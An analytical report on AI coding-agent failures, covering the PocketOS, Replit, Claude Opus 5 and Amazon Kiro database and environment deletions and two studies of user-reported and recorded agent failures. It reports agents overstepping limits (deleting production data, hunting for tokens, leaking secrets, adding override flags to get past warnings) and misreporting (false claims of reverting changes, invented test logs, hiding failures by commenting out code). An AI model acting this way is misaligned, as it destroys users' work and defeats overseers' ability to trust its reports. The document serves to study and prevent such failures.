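The simplest way to prevent the loss would have been for the agent to stop at the mismatch and ask. Crane had written safety rules for the project, and Cursor advertised "destructive guardrails" for production systems. But a rule in a prompt only makes a bad action less likely. Crane concluded that enforcement has to be built into the services the agent calls, which can reject a request regardless of the model's output.

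A token with less access might have prevented the deletion. Crane complained that every Railway token was "effectively root", able to do anything the account's owner could do. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A Railway token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token can cover a single environment, such as staging. Crane's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

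Even a narrower token of this kind might not have prevented the deletion. These tokens differ in which projects and environments they cover, but Abdelwahab doesn't describe any as limited to particular operations. Custom web addresses usually belong to the live site, so a token for managing them would probably have had to cover production, where it might still have been able to delete a volume. PocketOS needed a token that could only change web addresses. Railway's connection for AI agents comes closer to that. It offers a fixed set of tools, lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach, and leaves no token on disk for an agent to find.

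It is unclear how well PocketOS had separated staging from production. The agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. The environments may have shared the volume, or the agent may have picked the wrong one. Separate volumes would have prevented the loss only in the first case. Separate accounts, with no production token in any file the staging agent could read, would have prevented it in both.

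Crane also wanted a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. An ordinary "are you sure?" would have been much weaker because, as developers on the forum Hacker News pointed out, an agent intent on deleting something would answer yes. One of them had built a stronger version, in which the first request changes nothing and returns a list of what would be deleted and a one-time code that the second request must include. An agent might stop if it read "production" in the list, but otherwise it would send the code. Will Madden of Prisma, which makes database tools, describes a similar weakness in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026). When a warning blocks a command, the error message often includes the option that overrides it, and the agent adds that option and tries again.

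Delayed deletion doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. Railway already waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions made in its web dashboard, but it carried out those requested by a program immediately. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so even a one-hour delay would have been enough. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and to the backups. It also emails the owner a link for cancelling the deletion, according to its reply in meirelon's *Detached volumes can't be deleted*. The delay confused meirelon, who saw the volumes still listed, assumed the deletions had failed and kept repeating them, but this is a minor problem compared with losing a database. In the earlier example of agent A, a delay would leave the failure rate at 1% but remove most of the expected loss, which came from one deleted database.

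The last barrier would have been an independent backup. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all of that volume's backups, so they could help PocketOS undo a bad edit but not recover a lost volume. A nightly copy at another provider, under a password that no agent could reach, would have limited the loss to about a day of bookings. Railway did keep "disaster backups" at another site, which presumably made the recovery possible. But it kept them for events such as hardware failure, and Crane could not see them or restore from them. PocketOS did not know these backups existed, so it could not plan around them.

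### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, run a destructive action nobody had requested, and not read Railway's documentation. It added, "I violated every principle I was given." Crane called this a written confession, and many headlines also used the word "confession."

The agent's explanation is weak evidence about the cause. A language model produces an explanation the way it produces any other text, by continuing the conversation so far. By then the conversation contained the safety rules, the deletion and a question from the owner of the lost data, so an apology listing the broken rules was a likely continuation whatever led to the deletion. The model can reread the transcript, but it has little or no access to the computation behind its earlier choice. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an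 AI agent “deleted our production database”* also advised readers to be cautious because some of the details came from the chatbot.

The confession is also overstated. The rule it quotes prohibits destructive git commands, which act on a project's version history. The request to Railway was not a git command, so the agent extended the rule to cover what it had done. A sensible person would extend it the same way, but the quotation doesn't show that the agent considered the rule before the deletion and ignored it.

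An earlier agent's explanation was wrong on a point its user could check. In July 2025, the coding agent of Replit, a platform for building and running applications, deleted a database and said it had "panicked". It also told its user, the investor Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin then recovered the data, and according to The Stack (2025), Replit's own beginners' guide said that rollbacks could include database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, its false statement could have done more lasting harm than the deletion.

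A full session log would make it easy to check some of what the PocketOS agent wrote, such as whether it opened Railway's documentation or looked up the volume before deleting it, but Crane published only the command and the confession. Finding the cause would take more work. An investigator could read the reasoning the agent wrote before the request, then rerun the same situation many times, with and without the token or the safety rule, and compare how often the agent deletes the volume.

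Physical traces can also help establish the cause. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a database in which every section managed by Prisma was empty and another section was untouched. A general command to delete the database would have emptied both, so the investigation narrowed to Prisma's own commands and then to the settings that had let one of them reach production. The investigator was the AI that had caused the wipe, but its conclusion deserves more trust than a confession because anyone can check the same traces.

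### What a careless person could have done

The PocketOS deletion can be blamed on the model for guessing, or on the infrastructure for letting a wrong guess destroy both the data and the backups. A tired developer who sent the same request with the same token, meaning to delete a staging volume, would have lost both just as quickly. One developer on Hacker News thought that "100% a human could have made this mistake", and this seems right as far as the damage is concerned, because the token, the request and the backups would have worked the same way for anyone.

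A careless person might not have got that far. Someone deleting a volume by hand would probably have used the dashboard, which allowed 48 hours to undo the deletion. To repeat the agent's mistake, a developer would have had to treat a credential problem as a reason to delete storage, search unrelated files for a token, and write a raw request without checking what the volume contained. Some people would do this, but most would have asked a colleague first. An agent can take all these steps in moments, and the same situation can arise in thousands of companies.

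The deletion happened mostly because of the model's behaviour, but the infrastructure made it so damaging. A better model would make such failures less frequent but no less severe. Railway and PocketOS could reduce the severity without waiting for a better model. Many commenters blamed Crane for trusting the agent, and people made a stronger version of this argument about user error after an outage at Amazon.

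### Replit: one database for testing and production

The agent that deleted Lemkin's data nine months earlier did not need a stray token. Lemkin had spent nine days building an application by "vibe coding", which means describing the software to an AI and letting it write the code. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, reports that the agent saw empty results from a database query and ran commands that deleted 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period without changes, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters, but nothing in Replit's software enforced the freeze.

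Lemkin had not known that the test and live versions of the application used the same database. A careless person testing a change on that platform could also have destroyed the records. The Stack notes that "production" is a grand word for a quickly built trial project and that Lemkin did not publish the full sequence of prompts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised separate databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit now runs test and live databases on different infrastructure.

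### Claude Opus 5: production as a scratch database

Three months after the PocketOS deletion, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 access to a personal project's live Supabase database and had it repair the database's structure. On 28 July 2026, the agent ran the Prisma command "migrate diff", and all 22 tables disappeared, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

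The command's name suggests a harmless comparison. To work out what the database should look like, however, older versions of Prisma replay every past change to its structure in a second, disposable "shadow database". Madden explains that Prisma empties this database at the start of each run, without asking. The agent had supplied the address of the production database as the shadow database. In simplified form, the run went like this:

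```
shadow database = address of PRODUCTION
empty the shadow database
replay all past structural changes there
compare the result with the intended structure
```

A person can make this mistake too. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a Railway customer called azarapersi describes running the same command with the same wrong address at around the same time, and doesn't mention an agent. The command dropped all the tables of a live business. Railway's new 48-hour delay on deleting volumes did not help, because the command emptied the database but left the volume in place. The customer had no automatic backups, and Railway replied automatically that it could not restore the data.

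The case for blaming the infrastructure is therefore even stronger here than in the PocketOS case. The agent put one address in the wrong place, and the tool then deleted the data. The agent did not have to search for a key or decide to delete anything. A rule against deletion might not have stopped it, and a human reviewer could easily have approved a command that appears only to compare two structures. The agent was partly at fault because it did not check which database the address belonged to.

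### What changed between the incidents

Replit's agent had used Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. A year later, an agent running Opus 5, a newer and better model, still deleted a production database. Three publicized cases can't show whether such losses became more or less frequent per task, because the number of people using agents also grew.

Safeguards also improved, but each company mainly fixed the weakness in its own product. Replit's separate databases and Railway's delay protected only their own customers, so neither could protect a database at Supabase. Prisma added protection one command at a time. It already required explicit human consent before an agent it detected could run its most destructive commands. On 17 July 2026, Prisma (2026) extended this check to another command that can discard data. Eleven days later, the Opus 5 agent emptied its database by running a comparison.

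Prisma 8, which Madden presented two days after that loss, has no shadow database and no command for resetting a database. Madden, who is promoting a new tool, has an interest in calling these disasters "tool failures", but removing a dangerous step does protect both people and agents. Madden admits that it can't protect a database whose password the agent holds, because the agent can bypass Prisma and connect directly. To address this, Prisma plans to run the changes on its own servers and back up the database immediately beforehand. The agent would request changes with a token and would never need the database password.

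## Amazon's Cost Explorer outage and the dispute over its cause

Four months before the PocketOS deletion, Kiro, one of Amazon's own coding agents, was involved in an outage. Amazon, which both uses and sells Kiro, blamed the engineer who was using it.

### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents out computing power and storage. Its Cost Explorer service shows customers what they are spending. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer stopped working in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. AWS has 39 regions, each a separate group of data centres.

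The Financial Times revealed the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. An environment is everything a service runs on, including its servers, settings, storage and network connections. The outage lasted 13 hours. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The public therefore doesn't know what fault Kiro was trying to fix, what exactly it deleted or why recovery took so long.

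The outage did little harm. Customers in one region could not look up their costs, but their programs and data were unaffected, and Amazon received no inquiries about it. Two months earlier, a bug in ordinary automation software had caused a far more serious 15-hour AWS outage that disrupted Alexa, Snapchat and Venmo, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. But the same decision by an agent working on a storage or database service could have caused much wider disruption.

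### Why deleting and rebuilding can look sensible

Engineers often delete and rebuild environments on purpose. Many teams keep a written description of each environment that a tool can use to create its servers and settings. When a test environment isn't working properly, rebuilding it can be quicker than working out which of several hundred settings is wrong. Rebuilding also removes any stray changes people made by hand.

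The table compares two ways of repairing an invented service that has one wrong network setting.

| | Correct the setting | Delete and rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Final configuration | Matches the description | Matches the description |
| Time offline | Seconds, if any | Until every part works again |
| Data held only in the environment | Kept | Lost without a backup |
| Other systems that connect to it | Keep working | Fail, and may need new addresses or keys |
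| If the repair fails halfway | Service still runs, with the old fault | No service to return to |

Someone who checked only the final configuration would rate the two repairs equally. They might even prefer the rebuild, because it needs no diagnosis and also fixes unnoticed faults.

The written description leaves out live state, which is what builds up while the service runs, such as stored records, waiting jobs and undocumented emergency settings. It may also leave out other systems that rely on the service. Recovery time is easy to underestimate because a new server can start in minutes, while refilling its database takes hours. A service that summarizes customers' spending has a lot of data to reload, which might account for much of the 13 hours, but Amazon has not confirmed this.

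Training could encourage an agent to ignore these consequences. Many coding exercises run their tests only after the agent has finished, in a sandbox with no customers. An agent that deletes and rebuilds everything there can get the same score as one that changes a single line. It is unknown whether this influenced Kiro.

An agent can also delete a live environment because it doesn't recognize that the environment is live. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website from a new laptop. Because of a small setup mistake on the laptop, the automation treated the live systems as duplicates that it could safely remove. It destroyed the site's network and services, along with a database holding years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and later wrote that letting the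 agent both make and execute the changes had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion.

### What Amazon and its employees agree on

Amazon attributed the Cost Explorer outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The engineer was using a role, or set of permissions, that was broader than expected. AWS told The Stack that this made it "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". By default, Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action, and users configure which actions it can take. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence because the same issue could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. It also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

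The employees who spoke to the Financial Times put more weight on how AWS had deployed Kiro. The company treated the agent as an extension of its operator and gave it the same permissions. The engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally required. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

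The employee used the plural because the newspaper had also reported an outage involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company accepted that it had occurred but disputed which division it had affected.

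Both sides agree that Cost Explorer failed in one Chinese region, that AI tools were involved and that the engineer's permissions were too broad. Amazon has not publicly addressed the report that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment. It called the interruption "brief" without saying how long it lasted.

They also don't specify whether Kiro's authorization prompts were switched on. If Kiro asked before deleting the environment and the engineer agreed, "user error" fairly describes at least part of what went wrong. If someone had turned the prompts off, the agent deleted the environment without asking, and the human mistake was allowing it to do so.

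Amazon's response to the outage supports the employees' account of the missing second approval. The company made peer review mandatory for production access, which would have been unnecessary if every such change had already required a second person's approval. Both sides may have had reasons to slant their accounts. Amazon sells Kiro, and some staff may have resented its managers' goal of having 80% of developers use AI coding tools every week.

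### User error or agent error

The broad permissions explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to.

Amazon is right that a person can do similar harm. In February 2017, an employee investigating a slow billing system for S3, Amazon's storage service, ran a standard command to remove a few servers but entered one value incorrectly and removed many more (Lee, 2026, *5 lessons from Amazon's S3 cloud blunder*). S3 failed across a whole region for about three hours, which affected sites such as Quora and Trello. Amazon treated this as more than user error and promised to address a flaw in the tool, which had allowed someone to remove too much capacity too quickly. By the same standard, an agent that deletes a live environment to fix a fault also needs fixing, regardless of who gave it the permissions.

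Calling the agent's involvement a "coincidence" implies that using it did not make the outage more likely. If most engineers use AI tools every week, those tools will be involved in many outages they did not cause, but in this case the agent reportedly chose the deletion itself. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) says that a manual action could have caused the same problem, but that an engineer would be unlikely to scrap and rebuild something to make a change unless the situation was dire.

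Suppose engineers make 1,000 changes a month using an overly broad role, with no second approval. This kind of outage would happen about once every eight years if people decide to delete a live environment in one of every 100,000 such changes, and about once a month if agents do so in one of every 1,000. A role without permission to delete the environment would prevent the outage in both cases. Amazon could therefore be right that access control was the thing to fix, but wrong to call the agent's involvement a coincidence. Settling the question would require outage rates for similar changes made with and without agents, which Amazon's statements don't include.

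The choice of label also affects how often such failures appear to happen. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records the outage as an AI incident, and its automatic classification lists AI as the main cause. Amazon classifies the same event as user error. A company that classified every such event this way would record no agent failures, even if its agents repeatedly deleted environments. A useful failure rate has to count the agent's harmful actions, whether or not a person was also at fault.

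### What each account implies for prevention

Amazon's account points to narrower roles and mandatory peer review. These are good measures whoever was to blame, because they also protect against tired engineers and faulty scripts. The employees' account suggests also giving an agent fewer permissions than the person running it. An engineer may need the power to delete an environment in a rare emergency, but an agent correcting a setting doesn't, and could do that task with a narrower credential of the kind PocketOS lacked.

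Peer review helps only if the reviewer examines the change. A reviewer would probably question a request clearly marked as deleting a production environment, but one anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were coming to rely on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether".

One Amazon team has since described a way to keep an agent's diagnosis separate from the decision to act. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), an agent investigates alarms from the live systems that serve Kiro's users. At 2:33 a.m. one Sunday, an alarm indicated that responses were stalling. The agent produced a diagnosis and recommended a next step in under 14 minutes, and the engineer on call decided what to do. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read information, and the team can restrict the rest. If all of those needed approval, a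 person would have to check about one call in 32.

With a similar arrangement for Cost Explorer, Kiro could have proposed the rebuild, and an engineer could have asked how long the service would be down. But repairs involve more changes than diagnosis, so an agent making repairs would need approval more often, and people who approve many requests may stop reading them carefully.

### The retail outages of March 2026

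Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a single week in March 2026. The worst lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out or viewing account information and product prices, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon's statement on the incidents gives no figure for lost orders, so any press estimates are unconfirmed.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, devoted a weekly operations meeting to the problem. The Financial Times reported that a briefing for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" since the third quarter of 2025 and listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor. Someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting, and the newspaper saw both versions. The edit may have hidden an embarrassing cause or corrected an unsupported claim, and the two drafts alone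 are not enough to determine which.

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays the newspaper's further report that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied on 11 March that there was any new approval requirement for engineers using AI. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code, and added that the newspaper had already corrected some of its initial assertions. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, counts this as Amazon's second public correction of the Financial Times in three weeks.

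In the one incident that involved AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. Those statements are consistent only if bad advice from a tool doesn't count as a cause. The engineer could have made the same mistake by reading the old page directly, although such a page may have a date or mention a retired system, and an AI summary can leave out these warnings. In Amazon's account, the engineer took the harmful action, rather than a coding agent acting by itself.

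Amazon did reportedly tighten its rules for critical systems. Treadwell announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, according to internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarizes. Engineers had to document each change to these systems and get two reviews before deploying it. Treadwell also acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI, according to documents that CNBC obtained.

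Reports of the reset and Amazon's denial can both be accurate, because the two-review rule, as reported, depends on which system is being changed, not on whether the engineer used AI. This is probably better than the sign-off rule Amazon denied introducing, because it is much easier to tell whether a change affects checkout than whether AI helped with it. If most engineers use AI, a rule for AI-assisted changes would also give senior engineers many harmless changes to review, while changes made without AI could still break checkout.

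### Whether the measures worked

The 90-day reset would have ended around June 2026. Amazon described safeguards in its statements about the December and March incidents but gave no outage counts from before and after the reset, so it is unclear whether the reset made outages rarer.

Even a sharp fall after March would be weak evidence. Amazon describes the incidents as separate and unrelated. If the site averaged one independent high-severity incident a week, it would have four or more in a week about once a year by chance. The next week would have one on average, a fall of at least three quarters, even if nobody had changed anything. A convincing comparison would cover many months and account for how many changes engineers made, since two reviews for every change could reduce outages just by slowing work.

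In November 2026, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported that the company had since revised its role guidelines to emphasize results for customers over how much engineers use AI. The earlier goal for weekly AI use gave engineers as much credit for handing an agent a risky production repair as for having it write a test.

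## A study of 547 failures reported by users of coding agents

The incidents at PocketOS, Replit and Amazon became widely known because a founder, an investor or a newspaper publicized them. Al Hasan and Biswas looked for lesser-known failures where developers report problems. Most projects on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, have a public issue tracker where users describe what went wrong.

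### From 16,586 complaints to 547 failures

The researchers collected 16,586 issues from the trackers of 13 systems, including Claude Code and Meta's Code Llama. They left out six agent frameworks because their trackers mostly contained interface and installation problems. They filtered the issues using a vote among three language models on whether each one described a safety failure, which left 789. The first author and two annotators read these and confirmed 547, rejecting setup errors, harmless bugs and feature requests presented as safety concerns. All 547 failures arose in ordinary work rather than from attacks on the agent.

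Al Hasan and Biswas also screened 68,816 papers to compare users' problems with what researchers had studied, and kept 185 that described failures in AI-generated code. They built a list of 33 risk types from the two collections. An incident could receive several labels, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%.

| Risk type | What the agent did | Incidents | Share | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
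| Constraint violation | Broke an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% | 2 |
| Destructive operation | Irreversibly deleted data, code or system files without permission | 134 | 24.5% | 0 |
| Authorization bypass | Got around an access limit | 100 | 18.3% | 0 |
| Contextual forgetting | Lost track of earlier rules or of the project's state | 89 | 16.3% | 1 |
| Deception | Claimed, without evidence, to have done something | 86 | 15.7% | 0 |
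| Fabrication | Produced false evidence, such as an invented test log | 53 | 9.7% | 0 |
| Architectural degradation | Introduced a large-scale design flaw | 25 | 4.6% | 2 |

Copyright violation shows the opposite pattern, with ten papers and one incident. Timing probably explains part of the mismatch. The papers date from 2020 to 2025, and for much of that period most tools could only suggest code, so they could not delete a database.

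In two trial batches, the annotators' labels matched the first author's almost perfectly. This means people can apply the labels consistently, but it doesn't verify the users' accounts.

### An agent told only to add code

One report, dated 30 September 2025, describes several of these failures. A developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live service on Cloudflare Workers, a platform that runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's network. The developer told the agent to add new code and leave all existing code alone, but it changed wrangler.toml, the file that configures the service and its deployment, and the system failed to start.

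When the developer objected, the agent claimed to have reverted the file, but the changes were still there. It also said that git diff, which lists changes, showed none.

The agent had also imported Amazon's library for S3 storage without checking that it would work on Cloudflare. The live service crashed because the library needed DOMParser, a browser component that Cloudflare's platform does not provide. The developer had to do an emergency rollback and spent several hours on the agent's mistakes.

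The agent broke the instruction in the first failure but arguably followed it in the second, since importing a library is a way of adding code. An obedient agent could therefore still have caused the crash. Write-protecting the configuration file would have prevented the first failure, and testing the change in a staging copy on the same platform would probably have exposed the second.

Al Hasan and Biswas classify the false claim about the revert as deception, a word they use for a pattern in the agent's output without making any claim about the agent's intent. The agent could have invented the empty diff, or it could have run git diff and misread the result, because the command on its own shows nothing once the changes have been committed. The label and the harm to a developer who believed the claim would be the same in both cases.

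### Severity and type of task

On the study's five-point severity scale, the annotators rated 176 of the 547 incidents as high, meaning severe but recoverable with a lot of manual work, and 150 as critical. Together these make up about 60% of the incidents. Data loss occurred in 170 incidents and security breaches in 101. In one critical case, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code over eight hours and added 555 lines that did not work. The user said this compromised 23 days of development.

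More than 65% of the incidents arose during bug fixing or during setup and configuration. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the risk of catastrophe "scales directly with environmental autonomy", meaning roughly how much the agent is able to change. This is plausible, but the counts can't establish it because the study doesn't include how often developers gave agents each type of task. If bug fixing and setup made up 70% of all tasks, a 65% share of the failures would make them slightly safer than average, but if they made up 30%, they would be about four times as risky as other work. Al Hasan and Biswas later warn against reading the figures as comparative risks.

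Severity within each type of task is better evidence. About 65% of the reported bug-fixing failures and 68% of the setup failures were of high or critical severity, compared with fewer than half of those in documentation and optimization. But only 18 incidents involved optimization, and users may not report mild failures in some kinds of work.

### What the reports suggest about causes

The most common contributing factor, found in 244 incidents, was what the researchers call instruction prioritization failure, in which the agent receives a restriction, such as "do not modify the database", but drops it while pursuing the main task. In 141 incidents, the agent handled a sensitive file as if it were any other. One user asked for help with a service that was returning an authorization error. The agent searched the computer for credentials, took secrets from a settings file and sent them in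 a request, which exposed them in an outside company's logs. The PocketOS agent also responded to a credential problem by searching for a key.

Another 122 incidents involved what the researchers call reward exploitation, in which an agent hides a problem instead of fixing it. One agent, asked to fix type errors, which occur when code uses the wrong kind of data, commented out the faulty code so that the program would ignore it. In 105 incidents the agent failed to retrieve the project's actual state. One agent relied on eight-day-old notes, concluded that a working login system was broken, and proposed to delete and rebuild it.

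These causes are less certain than the failures. Public reports rarely include a full record of the agent's work, so the annotators had to infer causes from users' descriptions. Some of the evidence is the agent's own explanation, such as "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it," which is no more reliable than the PocketOS agent's confession. Al Hasan and Biswas also suggest that the model's attention mechanism favours rewriting code over obeying restrictions, but they did not examine any model's internals.

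In a sample of 15 incidents, the researchers attributed nine to the model and six to the software around it. They call this result preliminary. The distinction matters because a company can fix the surrounding software without training a new model.

### Why 547 reports give no failure rate

OpenAI's simulations had a known number of tasks, but a collection of complaints leaves out the tasks that went well. The 547 failures are 3.3% of the 16,586 complaints, not of all tasks. If they came from 10 million tasks, the rate of reported failures would be one in 18,000, and if they came from a billion, one in 1.8 million. The true rate would be higher in both cases because many users never file a report.

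All 19 reports that Al Hasan and Biswas cite as examples come from Claude Code's tracker. They attribute the concentration of incidents in a few tools to those tools' popularity and active issue trackers, so the study can't show whether Claude Code is more dangerous than Codex.

Trends are just as hard to interpret. The monthly number of failure labels rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that such a count depends on how readily people report, how much they use the systems and how much harm each use causes. A doubling of any of the three would produce about the same jump.

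Contextual forgetting fell from 22 labels in September to 7 in December, although December's total across all categories was 179, close to the August peak of 182. A general drop in use or reporting would have reduced the other categories too, so agents may have become better at keeping track of a project. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that newer models with larger context windows may be responsible, but many reports don't name the model version.

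The researchers compare their approach to incident reporting in safety-critical industries. In aviation, American pilots and other workers have been able to report incidents confidentially since 1976, with limited immunity from penalties if they do so within ten days. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, warns that nobody verifies most of these reports. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures. The FAA generally advises against using the reports to measure distributions or trends, but considers them very effective for identifying hazards. The 547 incidents are likewise good evidence that agents break explicit restrictions and wrongly claim to have undone changes, but they are not a reliable measure of how often this happens.

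### A comparison with recorded sessions

Recordings of ordinary work give some idea of how much complaints exaggerate the typical failure. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions that developers had made public for each point where a developer objected to something the agent had done. This gave 16,118 episodes. Agents broke an explicit instruction in 38% of them, close to the 40% in the user reports. In 23%, they misreported their own work, usually by claiming success too early.

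The consequences were much milder than in the reports. About 90.5% of the episodes led only to extra effort or lost trust for the developer, and 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent finalized a release without confirmation, and in another, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 27% of their incidents critical, about 400 times the 0.07% here. The two scales differ, but a gap this large suggests that people seldom file a report unless something serious has happened.

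Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,900. This estimate is fragile, because the language model's severity grades matched the experts' only 64% of the time in a sample of 100 episodes. Wrongly grading one episode in 1,000 as hard to reverse would add about 16 cases, more than the 11 counted. The sessions also came from people willing to publish their work, so they leave out most companies' private code.

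The failures also tended to cluster. After a session with at least one failure, the next session in the same project had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without any. A developer who has just had trouble with an agent should therefore expect a higher than average risk in the next session in that project.

Tang and colleagues counted a failure only if the developer objected to it in the conversation, so a bad design choice that the developer accepted would not appear in their data.

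### The cloud bill and the missing design flaws

The $2,400 cloud bill shows that a delayed failure can still end up in a collection of complaints. The agent had set up an oversized database for only 35 megabytes of data, along with duplicate services and storage accounts. The database alone would have cost $2,250 over six months, nearly the whole bill. The incident received the top severity score, although a developer who noticed after one month would have lost only about $400. Only one other incident in the dataset involved this kind of overprovisioning.

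Nobody sends a bill for a bad data model, which may partly explain why the study includes only 25 cases of architectural degradation.

Al Hasan and Biswas divide these cases into two sub-types. A structural design flaw is a necessary feature built in a seriously harmful way. The online shop that stored addresses in its orders table would be an example, because customers needed to enter an address. An unwarranted abstraction is needless design added to a simple job. In one report, an agent working on a deployment script created wrapper layers that kept an outdated way of calling the code, when it could have updated the existing function.

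A developer who catches a needless wrapper early can usually delete it in minutes, but removing it takes longer once other code calls it. A flawed data model like the shop's is generally harder to fix, because the data needs repair as well as the code.

A failure had to pass several filters to appear in the study. Mengesha and colleagues describe similar filters for public incident databases: someone must detect the harm, recognize AI as the cause, record it and report it, and the database must then pick up the report and accept it as relevant. Because the pass rates multiply, modest differences at each step can produce a very large difference at the end. The table illustrates this with invented rates.

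| Step | Deletion | Design flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Developer notices the damage | 95% | 40% |
| Developer connects it to the agent | 95% | 30% |
| Developer files a report | 10% | 2% |
| Researchers keep the report | 90% | 50% |
| Share of failures in the final dataset | 8.1% | 0.12% |

At these rates, the study's 134 destructive operations would represent about 1,650 real ones, and its 25 design flaws would represent about 20,800. Design flaws would then be nearly 13 times as common as destructive operations, even though the dataset contains about five times as many destructive operations. Nobody has measured the actual rates, so it is unknown which failure is more common.

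The shop's team would probably have failed at the second step. The tax report exposed the missing addresses four features and several weeks of work after the agent made its choice, so the team could easily have blamed the account page. Even a user who traced the problem to the agent might not think it belonged on an issue tracker, since the agent had done what the user asked and the tests had passed.

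Other incident collections have the same gap. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that the databases it used define an incident as a single event, so harm that builds up gradually is unlikely to appear. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that media-based collections are more likely to include surprising or controversial cases. GitHub trackers don't depend on journalists, so they are a better source for dull failures, but someone still has to notice the failure and report it.

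### Failures found by building applications

Researchers at Columbia DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University, did not wait for complaints. They built more than 15 applications with five tools (Claude, Cline, Cursor, v0 and Replit) and recorded every failure, from small display errors to crashes. They sorted hundreds of failures, observed up to November 2025, into nine patterns:

- layouts that did not match the request
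- lost or inconsistent state while the application ran
- wrong business rules
- data-management errors
- broken connections to outside services
- security holes
- repeated code
- poor awareness of the codebase
- errors hidden from the user

Several of these failures could develop into architectural damage. The agents created redundant database columns and misunderstood data models, including ones they had designed. In one application, each ticket had two identifiers, and the agent used the wrong one to update a ticket's status. Agents also copied the code for connecting to a service into several functions instead of sharing it, so anyone who changed the access key would have to find every copy. As the number of files grew, the agents made more mistakes and sometimes edited the wrong component.

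Hidden errors make such damage harder to report. In a journal application, a user clicked a button to generate a summary. The request failed, but the screen kept showing "Generating…" because the agent's code sent the error only to the developer console. A user who had left all the coding to the agent would have had little reason to look there.

The nine patterns don't include deleted databases or bypassed permissions, which are prominent in the GitHub reports. This is probably because the researchers worked with new test applications, which have little valuable data and no customers. The GitHub reports are therefore biased towards sudden destruction, and the Columbia list towards faults that show up while someone is building a program. The post describing the patterns gives neither the number of requests nor a count for each pattern, so we can't calculate a failure rate from it either.

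### What the researchers recommend

Al Hasan and Biswas propose three controls for coding agents. First, an agent should have to read the current state of a project before making a high-impact edit, and edits to critical files should require a confirmed list of changes. Second, an agent's permissions should depend on its task, with rollback points and human approval for sensitive operations. Third, a claim of success should come with evidence that the software has collected, such as the commands run and the changes made.

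These proposals don't depend on the missing failure rate, because each addresses a failure that has happened. In the Cloudflare case, a list of changes produced by the software would have shown that wrangler.toml was still altered, whatever the agent claimed. A rollback point before the eight-hour session would have preserved the 3,421 deleted lines. Restricting permissions by task is harder because an agent must change code to fix a bug, but it rarely needs access to every file and password on the machine.

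Preventing the cloud bill would have required a different safeguard, such as a spending limit. Even if the agent had given accurate evidence that the database worked, a developer might have approved it without checking the price.

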